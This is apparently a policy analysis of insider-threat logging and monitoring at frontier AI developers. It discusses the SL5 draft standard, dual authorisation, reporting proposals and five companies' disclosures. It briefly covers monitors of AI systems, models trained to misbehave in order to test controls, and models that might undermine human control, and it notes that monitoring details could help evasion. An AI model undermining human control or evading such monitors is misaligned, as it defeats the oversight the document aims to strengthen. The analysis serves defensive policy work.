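Auditors usually check a system as it stands on a particular day. Guo and Tomlinson argue that this doesn't suit AI data centres, where models and data change constantly. They want automated, real-time logging wherever data are handled. Their draft does not specify the fields of an audit record, alert thresholds or retention periods, so an auditor could not use it alone to pass or fail a developer. They present the draft as groundwork for later guidelines and acknowledge that AI data centres have no established security standards yet. NIST is separately adapting its general catalogue of controls for AI systems, which may eventually supply some of the missing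 detail.

### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues also build on NIST's catalogue. Version 0.1 of their SL5 standard, dated March 2026, adds guidance to controls from ten of the catalogue's 20 families, but not to those in the audit and accountability family, which includes the rules on what a record should contain. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and security features in AI chips, and later versions will build on existing government standards for the rest. A developer that adopted only version 0.1 would therefore have almost no rules about logging.

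The new guidance covers logging in two places. The company logs everything that escorted visitors do in protected areas. It also continuously checks that its AI chips are running approved software and keeps tamper-evident logs of those checks.

Some of the other measures would make monitoring easier. The protected network has no connection to outside networks, and weights stay in isolated enclaves within it. All code must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run in an enclave, and staff may not use interactive coding tools there. Banning these tools would remove research notebooks, and the gaps they leave in the logs, from the systems closest to the weights. Researchers would lose some freedom to experiment, but they could still run untested code in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

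The draft requires dual authorisation for sensitive operations, and at least one of the two people approving an operation on weights must hold the highest of five sensitivity levels. The system can enforce dual authorisation by splitting an encryption key between two custodians. If the key is 1011, for example, one custodian might get four random digits, 0110, and the other would get 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random digits differ. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back 1011, but either share alone is compatible with all 16 possible keys. Real keys are much longer, commonly 256 digits. Once the custodians combine their shares, the machine holds the whole key, so it must log the operation and then erase the key.

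Monitoring also depends on a person's sensitivity level. At the two lowest levels, it consists of periodic criminal-record checks and audits of the person's accounts. At the highest level, the company intensively monitors what the person does on the most restricted systems. The task force leaves the techniques and the thresholds for action to its separate Sensitivity Levels Framework.

Repeated background checks can't replace this monitoring. The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. If a problem such as a large debt arises at a random time, the next check is on average nine months away at the lowest level and still six and a half months away at the highest.

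Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against foreign intelligence services and ask whether the government would have to help. They don't know how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and they question how much assurance that gives.

OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief are among the contributors, but according to the acknowledgements, this doesn't imply endorsement. It also doesn't mean that either company meets the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practices at leading AI companies fall short of SL5. It predicts that, on the present path, AI will automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

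### What developers could report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave developers to decide what to put in their reports on internal use. Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to fill that gap. For insider threats, they ask each developer to report, among other things:

- whether it logs all interactions with its internal models;
- whether it analyses those logs for unusual patterns;
- roughly how many employees and contractors can query the models, fine-tune them or reach the weights;
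- how many can use versions with reduced safeguards, such as helpful-only models.

Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer report in full when it starts using a substantially riskier model internally. If new evidence undermined its earlier argument that the model was safe to use, the developer would have 14 days to send an update. Otherwise it would report every three months. Each report would include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain any evidence it leaves out.

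The questions about logging would be more useful if the answers had to include test results. In the invented coverage tests, the company logged 34 of 40 helpful-only queries from a sandbox, but its managers could believe that they logged everything and answer yes. For AI systems that monitor other AI systems, Delaney and colleagues do ask what share of known bad behaviour the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. Developers could stage misuse to measure and report the same figures for their monitoring of staff.

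The number of people with access would be more useful if the company also reported how many of them used it in the past quarter. If few did, the company could probably withdraw access from many of the others, but if nearly all did, the regulator should ask more about who reads the logs.

### What five developers have disclosed

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations on insider threats go beyond what companies currently report. Anthropic did, however, disclose in its February 2026 risk report that sophisticated insiders remained out of scope for ASL-3, the security standard it was then applying. These insiders include people who work with a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

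In the same month, Anthropic set a public goal of keeping comprehensive central records of its critical AI development work, which it planned to have AI search for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Meeting that goal would address much of the problem, but setting it is not evidence that the protection works. In late April, Delaney and colleagues still cited the exclusion as an example of what leading developers couldn't yet do. It is safest to assume the exclusion applies until Anthropic withdraws it and someone outside the company has tested the new defences.

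The table sets the companies' own statements beside evidence that others can check.

| Company | What it has said | Evidence from outside or after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sophisticated insiders are out of scope; central records are a goal (February 2026) | An unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | Safeguards must withstand malicious people inside the company (April 2025) | Outside researchers reached internal systems; METR studied the Hugging Face attack but not the safeguards (July and August 2026) |
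| Google DeepMind | It describes safeguards for internal use in which a model might undermine human control (September 2025) | At Linwei Ding's trial, prosecutors proved that he had copied files for about a year |
| Meta | Only a small number of experts may have access to models that reach its highest risk level (February 2025) | RAND cites press reports that model weights leaked |
| xAI | Its security can stop a motivated thief who isn't working for a state (August 2025) | After users noticed Grok's odd answers, xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review of prompts (May 2025) |

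Readers cannot work out from these statements how many people at any of the companies can use a helpful-only model, or what share of those people's queries the company logs. Google DeepMind's statement covers misbehaviour by models rather than by staff. xAI's covers theft by outsiders without state backing, who are much easier to guard against than a well-placed employee.

The outside evidence isn't good enough to rank the companies either. It consists mostly of failures that became public, and a company with no known failures may have good security or poor detection. More is known about Google's monitoring in 2022 and 2023 than about most other companies' because prosecutors had to prove their case in court. The Meta leak is the table's weakest evidence about insiders because Meta had given the weights to outside researchers.

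Anthropic tests its monitoring of AI systems by training some models to misbehave and checking whether its controls detect them, according to Delaney and colleagues. An equivalent test of staff monitoring would use staged misuse, with an outside observer counting how many attempts the analysts noticed.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Outsiders can't judge a company's monitoring without details, but an insider could use some of those details to evade it. Delaney and colleagues therefore propose that developers send regulators their insider-threat evidence in a confidential annex, separate from the material suitable for a public summary. They point out that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.

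A blanket rule of secrecy would hide too much. In the invented coverage tests, the company recorded 88 per cent of actions and linked 65 per cent to the right person. Publishing those totals would let outsiders compare companies and see whether they improve, without revealing which systems have gaps. The results for each system, the alert thresholds and the names of reviewers belong in the annex. Very small numbers may need rounding. If exactly four people can export weights, that figure could help a foreign intelligence service, while "fewer than ten" would be almost as useful to other readers.

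Under SB 53, a developer may remove material from its published documents to protect security or trade secrets. It must describe in general terms what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators could then compare what the company told the public with what it knew at the time.

In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written for clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations of AI companies after the November elections. It recommends that companies review how they retain documents and check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company could apply this advice to monitoring by keeping one internal list of its claims about monitoring, with the test result or log that supports each one. It should correct any claim for which it can't find support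 before an investigator asks about it.

Delaney and colleagues recognise that a confidential annex is useful only if the regulator has people who can assess it. Thieves could also steal annexes from the regulator, so it has to protect them and log access to them as carefully as developers protect their own records. After reading each annex, the regulator could publish a short finding on whether the developer had tested its monitoring of staff and whether anyone independent had watched the tests.
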